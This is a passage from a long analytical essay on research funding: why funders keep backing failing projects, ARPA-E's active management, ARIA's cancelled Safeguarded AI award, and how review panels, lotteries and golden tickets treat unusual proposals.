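Even a funder that isn't influenced by pride or politics may keep paying for projects it should never have started. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed why in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). Their paper is about loans, but the argument also applies to grants if "return" means whatever the funder values.

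Suppose researchers know whether their projects are sound or weak, but the funder doesn't. The first round of each project costs $1 million. A sound project then produces $1.5 million of value. A weak one produces nothing yet, but the funder can spend another $1 million on a second round. That round has an 80 percent chance of producing $2 million if the funder also spends $0.4 million on close supervision, and a 40 percent chance with light supervision, which costs nothing.

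A weak project costs $2.4 million and yields an expected $1.6 million, so a funder who knew this at the start would refuse it. But once the funder has spent the first $1 million, finishing the project costs only $1.4 million, so the funder expects to gain $0.2 million by continuing. Researchers with weak projects can foresee this, so they apply. If seven sound projects and three weak ones receive grants, the funder gains $0.5 million on each sound project and loses $0.8 million on each weak one, for a net gain of $1.1 million. If the funder could credibly threaten to stop weak projects, researchers who would rather not start than be cut off halfway wouldn't apply with them, and the funder would gain $3.5 million from the sound projects alone.

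A single rich funder's threat to stop funding a project is hard to believe, because the funder would lose money by carrying it out. If each funder has only $1 million for grants, a second funder must pay for the second round. To recover its $1 million on average from a project with an 80 percent chance of returning $2 million, the second funder needs $1.25 million of that return. This leaves $0.75 million for the first funder, which can expect to gain $0.2 million from close supervision (0.8 × 0.75 − 0.4) and $0.3 million from light supervision (0.4 × 0.75), so it chooses light supervision. The second funder expects this, even though it can't observe the supervision, and refuses to pay $1 million for a project now worth only $0.8 million. This refusal is credible because nobody would gain by backing down.

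Having several small funders doesn't always prevent continued support for failing projects. Research funders usually share credit and influence instead of cash, and if they exchange full information and act together, they can behave like one rich funder. Dewatripont and Maskin also warned that dispersed funding can discourage slow but worthwhile projects. A rich funder's inability to refuse further funding helps these projects by making the promise not to terminate them, as in Manso's model, easier to believe.

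### Telling tolerance from escalation

Tian and Wang linked investors' tolerance of failure to innovation. They measured tolerance by how long an investor had kept funding start-ups that eventually failed. Guler would count some of this behaviour as escalation, and an investor who kept funding them only to please its partners would score as highly tolerant. The link to innovation was stronger for ventures with a high risk of failure, where patience should matter most.

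The two findings are compatible, because an investor who is slow to stop may waste money in late rounds and also rescue a few companies that others would have abandoned. Tian and Wang's data on listed companies' patents can't show whether the rescued companies were worth what the investor lost on the others.

Experienced investors can also honestly disagree about a struggling company. In *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), Guler found that industry experience, experience taking companies public and geographic proximity helped explain how venture capital firms handled unsuccessful companies, but not successful ones. Guler infers that signs of failure are harder to interpret than signs of progress.

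A funder can calculate how long it is reasonable to keep supporting a project. Suppose the funder thinks the computer scientist's method for detecting mistakes has a 30 percent chance of being sound. If the method is sound, each year of work has a 50 percent chance of making it succeed on large networks. Each year costs $1 million, and success would be worth $15 million.

| Failed years so far | Chance the method is sound | Expected value of another year |
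|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $2.3 million |
| 1 | 18% | $1.3 million |
| 2 | 10% | $0.7 million |

The funder should pay for a second year after the first fails, but not for a third. If success were worth only $10 million, a second year would be worth $0.9 million, and the funder should stop after the first failure. So the same renewal could be tolerance of failure or escalation of commitment, depending on how likely the funder believed success was and how much they believed it was worth.

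The best evidence of whether a funder is tolerating failure or escalating its commitment is what it wrote down before the results came in. If it expected two failed years and is now paying for the second, it is being tolerant. If it expected success in one year and, each time the project failed, has raised its estimate of what success would be worth, it is probably escalating. Other evidence includes whether the next round will test something new, and whether the funder is equally patient with comparable projects that a previous official chose.

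A funder deciding whether to continue a project can ask whether it would take the project over, with everything already built, if another funder offered it for the cost of the remaining work. This is a fairer and more reliable test than asking "would we start this today?", which leaves out the trained team and working equipment the project already has.

### Funders who admit failure

Some funders have tried to make failure less embarrassing. While Paul Brest was president of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, it held an internal contest for the worst grant, in which staff described failures they had learned from. In 2007 the foundation published *Hard Lessons about Philanthropy and Community Change*, an account of a neighbourhood programme in the San Francisco Bay Area that had cost more than $20 million and fallen short of its aims.

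A contest like this makes failure less damaging to an officer's reputation, because an officer with nothing to enter stands out. But it mostly deals with grants that have already clearly failed, and there seems to be no evidence that it led Hewlett's staff to end weak grants sooner. Staff may also prefer to enter failures with an interesting lesson over grants they should simply have stopped earlier.

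Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked its staff to make predictions, with probabilities, about many of their grants, and in 2022 it published an analysis of how hundreds of these predictions had turned out. Predictions are a stronger safeguard than reviews written afterwards because staff make them before there is a failure to explain. They are less useful if they cover only easy questions, such as whether a grantee will hire someone, or if the person who made them also judges whether they came true.

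The US National Children's Study shows how long a public funder can take to stop. Congress authorised it in 2000, and NIH planned to follow 100,000 children from before birth to age 21. By late 2014 NIH had spent more than $1.2 billion and enrolled only a few thousand children in a pilot study. NIH's director, Francis Collins, then asked outside advisers to review the study, and cancelled it after they concluded it was not feasible as designed.

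Congress had kept funding the study each year, so NIH could not treat it like an ordinary grant. Its aim of learning how early environments affect children's health was also popular and sensible, which made the poor design harder to abandon. NIH later funded a different programme that combined existing groups of children. Separating the aim from the project in this way can make the project easier to stop, because officials don't have to say the problem was unimportant.

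### What might help

Staged payments are the most common remedy. They limit how much a funder has committed at any time, but they only help if the funder is willing to stop. The venture capitalists in Guler's study kept investing even though they could have stopped at every round.

Staged funding also has a weakness that follows from the soft budget constraint. Suppose a project has five stages costing $1 million each and will be worth $3 million when complete. At the start it is a bad investment, with an expected loss of $2 million. But after three stages only $2 million of spending remains, so finishing it is the right decision. To avoid such projects, the funder has to put the most informative test in the first or second stage, before completion becomes worthwhile. If reviews are spread evenly across the project, the crucial one may come too late.

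A funder can also set criteria for stopping in advance. In *Planning to Deliberate Thoroughly*, Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) asked people to plan to think carefully at a critical point. In three experiments, one modelled on the escalation literature and two on poker, the plan made people less likely to stick with a failing course. Because participants planned to reconsider rather than quit automatically, the experiments support a scheduled review more directly than a fixed rule for stopping.

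Fixed rules have a drawback in exploratory work, because the most useful result may be one that nobody anticipated. A funder that requires the computer scientist's method to detect 80 percent of mistakes within two years might end a project that detects only half of them but finds all the dangerous ones. A reasonable compromise is to set the threshold and date in advance, and allow the funder to override them only with a written explanation. Officials would find it harder to change the criteria unnoticed, but could still respond to unexpected results.

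Another proposal is to judge officials on how carefully they made a decision instead of on how it turned out. A 1992 comparison of remedies for escalation made this idea popular. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a 2021 attempt to reproduce the result failed. The replicators copied the original materials as closely as they could, then tried again with a stronger form of accountability. Judging officials this way may still be fair to them, but there is little reason to expect it to make them stop bad projects.

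The remaining remedy is to have someone other than the original decision-maker decide on renewal. The California bank data support it, and *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones in a real organisation. In the 2025 replication of Staw's experiment, people who had inherited the decision gave the failing division 7 percentage points less of the budget than people who had made it themselves, which suggests a modest benefit. According to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 test of changing the decision-maker had mixed results.

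The new decision-maker also has to be independent of both the project and the person who chose it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that someone who already likes the project may reinvest as much as the person who chose it. *Vicarious entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) reports that people also put more into another person's failing investment when they felt a psychological connection to that person, for example after taking their perspective, so a close colleague of the original decision-maker is a poor choice.

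An outsider, however, knows less about the project and may underestimate a result that needs explaining. New officials may also cancel their predecessors' good projects to free money for their own. A funder could reduce both risks by letting the original officer present the evidence and having someone with no other use for the money decide.

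## Programme managers with fixed terms and the power to stop projects

Some agencies regularly replace the people who choose projects, hiring them for terms of only a few years. The US Department of Defense set up the first of these agencies, now called DARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. ARPA-E has applied the same model to energy research since 2009, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has its own version. ARPA-E and ARIA call their programme managers "programme directors".

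### How the ARPA model works

A manager usually comes from a university, a company or another part of government, and leaves the agency after three to five years. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), a new ARPA-E manager may spend the first 18 months of a three-year term designing a programme. The manager looks for a neglected technical problem, discusses it with researchers and companies, and defends the plan to colleagues. A typical programme might give ten teams $3 million each. A 2010 programme on new ways to store electricity for the grid considered only proposals with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour.

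The manager then picks the teams, often backing rival technologies for the same problem, and agrees milestones with each. ARPA-E managers consult outside reviewers but can overrule them, and DARPA managers don't have to consult any. Each ARPA-E team reports its progress every quarter, and the manager rates the project green (on track), yellow (behind, but able to recover) or red (missed a major milestone and may not recover). In response, the manager can change the targets, deadline or budget, or end the project.

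Researchers have much less freedom under this arrangement than HHMI investigators do, and Manso's model suggests that they will explore less. Azoulay and colleagues reply that most of the exploration happens one level up, when the manager chooses the problem and the approaches. If a manager funds five rival battery designs, each with an independent 20 percent chance of working, most will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. The manager can therefore tolerate individual failures, but a team that could lose its money at the next quarterly review has a reason to prefer work that will look good within three months.

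In the 1960s and 1990s, DARPA issued broad calls for proposals and funded people it trusted. Under Tony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2008, it made more use of go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. The share of its funding that went to academic researchers halved in those years, but Tether was also moving the agency towards applied military work, so the milestones may not have been the cause.

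### What a fixed term changes

If an ARPA-E manager takes 18 months to launch a programme of three-year projects, the manager's term ends when the projects are half finished. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that 70 percent of the projects it examined had at least one change of manager.

A new programme manager did not choose the projects they inherit, so they should find it easier to stop weak ones. But when the previous manager leaves, a good project can also lose the one person who believed in it. About half of ARPA-E's projects were funded on a manager's judgement and would have been rejected if reviewers' scores had decided the matter. A successor who shares the reviewers' doubts has little reason to defend such a project, and also has a new programme to design.

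A fixed term also makes long-term promises harder to believe. A manager with a year left can tell a team that early failures won't count against it, but cannot bind the next manager. Azoulay and colleagues add that a programme's success or failure does not necessarily affect its manager's next job, which weakens the manager's motive to hide failures but also to choose projects carefully.

ARPA-E's records show no clear effect of changing managers in either direction. After adjusting for the type of organisation and the original size and length of the award, projects that changed managers were no more or less likely to end early, or to finish with a green or red rating, but they were more likely to lead to a patent application. Projects that end early have less time to change managers, which could hide a tendency among new managers to stop projects. Extensions could help explain the patent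 result, because they give a project more time both to change managers and to apply for a patent.

### How ARPA-E's managers used their power

Most of the quantitative evidence on active management comes from Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, two researchers who analysed ARPA-E's internal records. The National Academies reported these results from their work on the agency's first six years:

| Measure | Result |
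|---|---|
| Average award | $2.3 million |
| Average change in budget | $0.2 million more |
| Average change in length | Half a year longer |
| Projects with at least one milestone added or removed | 45% |
| Quarterly ratings | 55% green, 38% yellow, 7% red |
| Projects that never had a red rating | 61% |
| Projects ended early | 25 of 440 |

Managers therefore changed projects far more often than they stopped them, and on average they gave projects more time and money. The 45 percent figure is probably too low, because the database did not record changes to the target or due date of an existing milestone.

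The terminations amount to about 6 percent of projects. Elsewhere the same assessment counts only 234 completed projects, which would make the figure 11 percent. Both figures are well below the rate in Small Business Innovation Research, a US programme that funds research in small companies. *On the Failure of R&D Projects* reports that 624 of 1,878 projects in that programme (33 percent) ended before technical completion. The comparison is rough because small companies may drop projects for reasons of their own, but giving a manager the power to stop projects evidently doesn't guarantee that the manager will stop many.

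Nearly all the terminated projects were rated red at the end. But 39 percent of all projects had been red at some point, and managers ended only about an eighth to a quarter of those, depending on which count of projects is right. About a third of red ratings improved in the following quarter, so a rule that ended every project at its first red rating would have stopped some that recovered. However, managers awarded the ratings and could rewrite the milestones, so a better rating did not always mean better research.

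In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that managers adjusted timelines especially often, and that they made changes more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or budget was cut were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size. A project cut from $3 million to $2 million, for example, tended to do worse than one that had $2 million from the start. Goldstein and Kearney see these adjustments as a way to control risk that lets an agency accept doubtful projects, much as investors in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model can when they are free to stop funding.

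This is consistent with managers cutting the right projects. But the cuts themselves may also have lowered output, because a team that has to finish early may lose staff and leave papers unwritten. Short-term outputs also cannot show whether a cancelled project would have led to something important five years later. The results suggest that managers can recognise projects that are going badly, but they are much weaker evidence of how often managers give up on a good idea.

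### Whether active management improves research

Measuring the effect of active management would require comparing similar projects with and without an active manager, and nobody seems to have done so. Existing studies compare ARPA-E's grantees with other organisations, so they measure the combined effect of the money, the management and the agency's choice of whom to fund.

Even this combined effect is uncertain. Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, reports that a second National Academies review found that companies with ARPA-E awards later gained more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 of the agency's start-ups and found that they patented more than other clean-energy start-ups but had no clear business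 advantage. Companies given equally large grants without supervision might have done as well.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that agencies experiment with the length of managers' terms, the frequency of reviews, and the size and length of projects. ARPA-E could, for example, randomly assign half of a programme's teams to annual reviews instead of quarterly ones. They also suspect that the parts of the model work best together. A manager who picks risky projects but cannot stop them may do worse than an ordinary review panel. All four authors had worked on the 2017 National Academies assessment, two as committee members and two as consultants, so the two publications are not independent endorsements of the model.

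The model also depends heavily on whom the agency hires. Lowry reports that ARPA-E has shifted towards late-career managers and people from national laboratories, and that a large majority of its managers have never worked at a start-up. The review recommended hiring from a wider range of backgrounds and judging managers partly on whether they take risks.

Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits only some kinds of research. The field needs a practical mission with measurable goals, which rules out high-energy physics and probably also NIH's effort to revolutionise the understanding of the brain. The technology should already exist but be immature, with a lot of room for improvement. And obstacles must keep private companies from developing it themselves, as they often do in energy and defence. This last condition can stop being true during a programme, and ARIA concluded in 2025 that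 this had happened to part of its largest AI safety effort.

### The plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. It aimed to let people use powerful AI in systems such as power grids without having to trust it. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. An AI system would then design the control software and supply a proof that the software met the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof and reject the software if the proof was wrong. The guarantee would be only as good as the model and specification, so people would still have to check those carefully.

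In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, current director Nora Ammann explains that the first version also had a political aim. Successful demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through such "gatekeepers".

| Part of the original plan | Purpose | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Mathematical languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Kept and enlarged it, and renamed it Tooling |
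| Machine learning | AI systems that can use those tools | Cancelled it before making the main award |
| Applications | Trials in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials | Let current projects finish, and moved new work to cybersecurity |

The scaffolding work had the variety typical of an ARPA programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory teams with partly competing mathematical approaches, all contributing to a single definition of the languages.

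For machine learning, ARIA planned to put £18 million, about 30 percent of the budget, into one non-profit organisation. It first offered £1 million to support up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. In June 2025 it opened the main competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October. The work was to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

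Applying to ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), was a lot of work. The call asked for 30 to 50 pages answering five technical and nine organisational questions. Applicants had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. Ideally, they would also show that the people they hoped to hire had agreed to join. For-profit companies and universities could not host the work directly, so most applicants would have had to plan a new institution.

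### Calling off the award

In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple described how the competition ended. He said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, supported this. He now thought general AI progress would soon provide many of the capabilities that the £18 million was meant to develop.

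Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select nobody. He had not considered abandoning the process "so close to applications closing". The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive when they called him.

Dalrymple was giving up part of a programme he had designed, which people often find hard. He had been ready to complete a selection he expected to produce no winner, until a less involved colleague suggested stopping. Stopping was also easier because no team had yet received the main award, so nobody had to declare a grantee's work a failure or lay off its staff.

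ARIA then revised the applications work, and in early 2026 it dropped a planned second call for proposals for uses in physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The work was originally meant partly to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to such systems, which mattered less once anyone could use them. ARIA kept funding the existing projects to their scheduled end and considered extending a few of the best.

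### A new director and a new thesis

Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as programme director. She had worked on the programme since before it began and had taken part in the conversation that ended the machine-learning competition. Because she knew the teams and believed in their work, good projects were less likely to lose their sponsor. But an outsider with no stake in the earlier decisions might have asked harder questions about the tooling work, which ARIA was about to expand.

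In the second version of the thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tooling that would let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. Ammann also justifies the change on the grounds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. DARPA had already shown that software with mathematical proofs of its security could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard, but the proofs took enormous effort. Ammann expects AI to reduce that effort.

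By May, ARIA had allocated all the tooling money but still had some left for applications. A cybersecurity call closed on 1 July, and as of December 2026 ARIA had not announced the winners. ARIA has since opened another call with no fixed end date. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams will work in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break what they build. ARIA reviews proposals each quarter, and warns that it may make no awards in a given quarter or close the call early.

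Cybersecurity fits the ARPA model better than the original political aim did, because the team quickly learns whether attackers can break a system. The short cycles might discourage ideas that take a year to show results. ARIA partly offsets this by funding longer projects in theory and infrastructure, and it kept those teams' contracts and objectives unchanged when the director changed.

### Responsiveness or a failed forecast?

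The decision was both. ARIA's forecast of AI progress failed, and ARIA responded before it had spent the £18 million.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the forecast mattered. Suppose the new organisation had a 50 percent chance of developing a capability worth £80 million, but only if AI companies did not develop it first. If ARIA thought there was a 20 percent chance that they would, the award had an expected value of £32 million (0.5 × 0.8 × 80), more than its £18 million cost. If that chance rose to 70 percent, the expected value fell to £12 million. ARIA should cancel if the chance rose above 55 percent, even if it had excellent applicants, because the expected value would then be less than the cost.

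ARIA could probably have acted sooner. Some of the models that surprised Dalrymple had come out before the call opened in June. The call asked applicants to predict how much general AI progress would improve their results without them, so ARIA already knew this might happen. One or two surprising models are weaker evidence than four or five, but they might have justified delaying the call until the autumn.

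Progress since then supports the new forecast. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific software toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If ARIA had made the award, the new organisation might have spent much of its first year hiring people to build things that AI companies were about to release.

The late change cost applicants money. Those with preparatory grants had been partly paid for their time, but the competition was also open to teams without them. If ten such teams had each spent £40,000 on a proposal, they would have lost £400,000 in total. That is only about 2 percent of the cancelled award, but it would have come from the applicants' budgets, not ARIA's. Applicants may also have used up goodwill with the donors they asked for pledges. No applicant or outside critic seems to have published an account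 of the cancellation, so the public record is almost entirely ARIA's own explanation.

A funder that wants to be able to cancel late can pay more of its applicants for their preparation, as ARIA did for a few. Otherwise, good teams may hesitate to apply again. Azoulay and colleagues warn that ARPA-style agencies depend on researchers' willingness to share unpublished ideas. A reputation for changing plans at the last minute could reduce that willingness.

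AI progress also could not replace everything that ARIA cancelled. ARIA wanted an independent non-profit with strong security and a board committed to the public interest, so the call allowed up to 40 of the 50 pages for organisational questions. Better commercial models can do the technical work, but they do not provide such an organisation. The programme now relies on models that AI companies control, and Ammann's open questions for the programme include whether those models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

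Under the 2025 timetable, the planned non-profit was also to take over maintenance of the tooling software in August or September 2027, shortly before the programme ended. The second thesis does not specify who will maintain it instead.

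## How review panels and lotteries treat unfamiliar proposals

An ARPA-E manager can fund a project that reviewers dislike. At most other agencies, reviewers' scores largely determine which projects are funded, so this initial selection limits how much exploration the agency pays for, however much freedom it gives the winners. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants propose something unusual, and a typical applicant has a 10 percent chance of success. If the unusual proposals do equally well, 20 of them win. If their chance is only 7 percent, a penalty like the one Veugelers and colleagues estimated at the European Research Council, 14 win. If a quarter of the 200 applicants write safer proposals the following year, the number of unusual proposals that win drops to 10 or 11.

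### Averaging the scores

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of 10. A safe extension of earlier work gets 7, 7 and 7, and an unusual idea gets 10, 9 and 1. The averages are 7.0 and 6.7, so the safe proposal wins, although two of the three reviewers prefer the unusual one. The unusual proposal would win on median score, 9 to 7.

When one reviewer scores a proposal far below the others, the average score may still be right, because that reviewer may have noticed a fatal flaw that the others missed. But on a scale that stops at 10, a reviewer who favors the proposal cannot show that the idea, if it works, could be worth a hundred ordinary successes.

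In the choice experiment by Carson and colleagues, scientists would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one extra unit of variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The unusual idea's scores have a variance of about 16, so at that rate the scientists would easily choose it, though they were looking at 30 scores per proposal rather than three. Applying their preferences to four sets of review scores with a tight budget changed an average of 5 percent of funding decisions compared with NIH's ranking by average score. Applying the preferences of the scientists who knew the subject best changed 10 percent.

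Discussion can make a divided panel more cautious. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 reviewers judged 97 projects. Reviewers were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. For example, if three reviewers scored an unusual proposal 10, 9 and 1, and the first two then lowered their scores to 8 and 7, its average would fall from 6.7 to 5.3.

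### A penalty for novelty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a grant competition at a US medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The organisers gave each of 142 reviewers 15 randomly chosen proposals. Some reviewers had never worked on the disease. Reviewers worked alone, did not know who had written the proposals, and scored each one's likely impact from 1 to 10.

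The researchers measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. A little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. A straight-line fit puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one, though it describes this pattern only roughly.

Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty. They adjusted for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text, but could do so for only 689 of the 2,130 reviews. They also could not rule out that very novel projects have worse prospects on average, in which case the reviewers may have been right.

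Reviewers did not disagree more about the most novel proposals than about the others. A typical novel proposal in this experiment therefore received scores more like 5, 5, 5 than 10, 9, 1, and combining them differently would not have helped it. Risk may cause more disagreement among reviewers than novelty does. In an experiment by Gallo and Schmaling, 605 experienced reviewers read mock review comments, and their scores varied more when the comments described a riskier project.

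A similar penalty may exist elsewhere. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a study of a Swiss programme in which scientists with more novel work received lower ratings and fewer grants.

### Reviewers who know the subject

A proposal can also be unfamiliar to a particular reviewer without being new to science. In the medical school experiment, the reviewers furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about one point higher than the closest experts did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so distance itself probably caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more faults. Ranking the proposals by their closest experts' scores alone moved each one by an average of 32 places out of 150.

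NIH applicants seem to benefit when reviewers work in their area. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. As Boudreau and colleagues summarise the results, proposals that cited committee members' work were more likely to win funding. The committee's decisions on those proposals also tracked a citation-based measure of quality more closely. The benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so replacing specialists with impartial outsiders could make the choices worse.

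The two studies may differ because NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss proposals together. If Li's pattern holds generally, an idea from outside the committee's specialities is at a disadvantage at NIH, because nobody on the committee is especially able to judge it or inclined to favour it.

### Hiding the applicants' names

Anonymous review should reduce favouritism towards familiar people, but reviewers still penalise novel ideas, as they did in the medical school experiment, where they saw no names. Anonymity also hides information about whether the applicant can carry out the plan. The Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for unorthodox research, therefore checks CVs, but only after reviewers have ranked the anonymous proposals, according to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*.

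Most evidence on anonymity concerns whether people consider it fair. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program*, studied an Austrian Science Fund (FWF) scheme for risky research that combines anonymous review with a lottery. Among the applicants surveyed, 97 percent of winners and 85 percent of losers found anonymity acceptable, while 81 percent of winners and 57 percent of losers found the lottery acceptable. Postdoctoral researchers thought anonymity had helped them. However, reviewers in small fields can often guess who the applicants are. One reviewer said that only seven other people could do the same kind of work, and had guessed one applicant correctly and another wrongly.

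### What panels do well

Panels exist partly to reject bad proposals, and a funder that rewarded novelty for its own sake would get many. A pair of keywords, for example, may be new only because the subjects have nothing to do with each other. An FWF board member told the evaluators, "We are not funding it because it is risky, but despite it being risky".

Reviewers seem better at filtering out weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. Lab Manager's *Researchers peer review system for awarding NIH grants is flawed* describes an analysis that concluded that NIH review could separate the top 20 percent of proposals from those in the bottom half. Within the top 20 percent, a project's rank was a poor predictor of how often other scientists would cite it.

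*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews other evidence that the exact cut-off is unreliable. In one Australian competition, 59 percent of the 620 winners would have lost with some other selection of reviewers. When a US stimulus law let one NIH institute fund 165 grants below its usual line, their citation impact per dollar did not clearly differ from that of 458 grants above it. No published trial seems to have tested whether AI-assisted review would rank grant proposals more reliably or treat unfamiliar ones better.

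### Drawing lots

If reviewers can identify sound proposals but cannot rank them, a funder can draw lots among the sound ones. Suppose a panel with money for 20 grants reads 100 proposals, funds the best 10, rejects 60 as weak and draws the other 10 winners from the remaining 30. Each of the 30 has a one-in-three chance, so if six are exploratory, two will win on average. A panel that disliked exploratory work might have picked one or none. But if that dislike led it to reject all six before the draw, the lottery would not help them.

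Funders draw lots at different stages:

| Funder | Where chance enters |
|---|---|
| Health Research Council of New Zealand (Explorer Grants) | Among proposals that pass peer review |
| British Academy (small grants) | Among proposals above a quality threshold |
| Swiss National Science Foundation | Only to break ties |
| Austrian Science Fund (1000 Ideas) | For about half of the grants, after a jury has chosen the others |
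| Villum Foundation (2025 call) | Among short expressions of interest, before anyone submits a full proposal |

SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias* describes the Swiss rule, and the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* describes the foundation's own draw. Villum's draw saves applicants and reviewers a lot of work, but it eliminates strong and weak ideas alike because it takes place before anyone has judged them. The other four rules use chance only to choose between proposals that reviewers considered about equally good.

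The clearest measured effect of lotteries is on who applies. The British Academy introduced its draw in 2022 for grants of about £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships and found that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian scholars. The academy had also hoped to reduce the burden on assessors, but the extra applications add work, since someone still has to check each one against the threshold.

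The results also became more equal. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, the non-white share of applicants rose from 25 to 35 percent over the first four rounds, and the non-white share of winners from 19 to 34 percent. By these figures, non-white applicants went from being about 30 percent less likely to win than white applicants to about 4 percent less likely. Had that gap stayed the same, the change in applicants would have raised the non-white share of winners only to about 27 percent, so roughly half of the increase came from more equal chances. This before-and-after comparison can't show that the lottery caused all of the change, and a more varied group of winners does not necessarily have more exploratory ideas.

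Lotteries seem to have little influence on how people write proposals. In a survey of New Zealand applicants cited by Vingre and colleagues, 69 percent said the lottery had not changed their approach and 75 percent said it had not changed the time they spent. Most Austrian applicants gave similar answers, but about half of the unsuccessful ones had not known there was a lottery.

### Do lotteries fund more novel work?

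The Austrian scheme provides the most detailed evidence. Two board members first score each proposal from 1 to 5, and those averaging about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury. The board separates proposals with sharply different scores, such as 5 and 2, from other low scorers, but jurors don't have to read either group. The jury then recommends some proposals for immediate funding and judges others worthy of funding. The board uses sealed letters to draw a similar number of winners from those others.

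Vingre and colleagues report that applicants with more novel publication records were more likely to win in the lottery, and conclude that the draw favours exploratory research. Because a fair draw cannot favour anyone, the pattern probably reflects chance in a small group or a problem with the comparison. A lottery can increase novelty only if the panel would otherwise have chosen safer work, and the evaluation has no record of what the panel would have chosen without the lottery.

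The jury, which FWF had asked to look for radical ideas, may have favoured risk. Among survey respondents whom it had chosen outright, 57 percent strongly agreed that their idea had a significant chance of failing, compared with 46 percent of those in the lottery and 40 percent of those rejected earlier. The first two groups contained only 30 and 39 people, and all respondents were describing their own ideas, some with hindsight. Still, these answers suggest that a panel can find radical ideas when asked to look for them.

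The evaluation also found that citations to later work varied more among 1000 Ideas winners than among winners of FWF's ordinary project grants (standard deviations of 3.0 and 2.5). Funders of risky research would hope for a wider spread, but it was almost as wide among rejected 1000 Ideas applicants. The scheme may therefore attract scientists with more variable results, whatever its selection method. Winners' publications became more novel than those of unsuccessful applicants, but showed no clear short-term gain in citations. This comparison includes grants that the jury chose, so it measures the effect of the whole scheme.

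A lottery could eventually provide much better evidence, because the winners and losers of a fair draw should be alike on average. But FWF had made only 107 grants by 2025, about half of them by lottery, and many of those projects are too recent to judge.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund an unusual proposal that the others would reject. In the Villum Experiment, three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous proposal. Each member may also use one golden ticket per call, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. Having only one ticket gives reviewers a reason to keep it for an exceptional proposal. Regranting offers similar independence by giving individuals their own budgets to award.

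Reviewers would often have a chance to use golden tickets, which let a single reviewer get a proposal funded. Wang cites Swiss data in which 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line. But a lone supporter may have made a mistake rather than seen something the others missed.

To find out which is more common, Wang examined 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang supposed that the organisers had accepted 10 percent more papers each year, and compared several ways of choosing the extra ones by how often they were later cited. Papers with the highest average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as the random draw, and 7.75 points worse than those with the highest averages.

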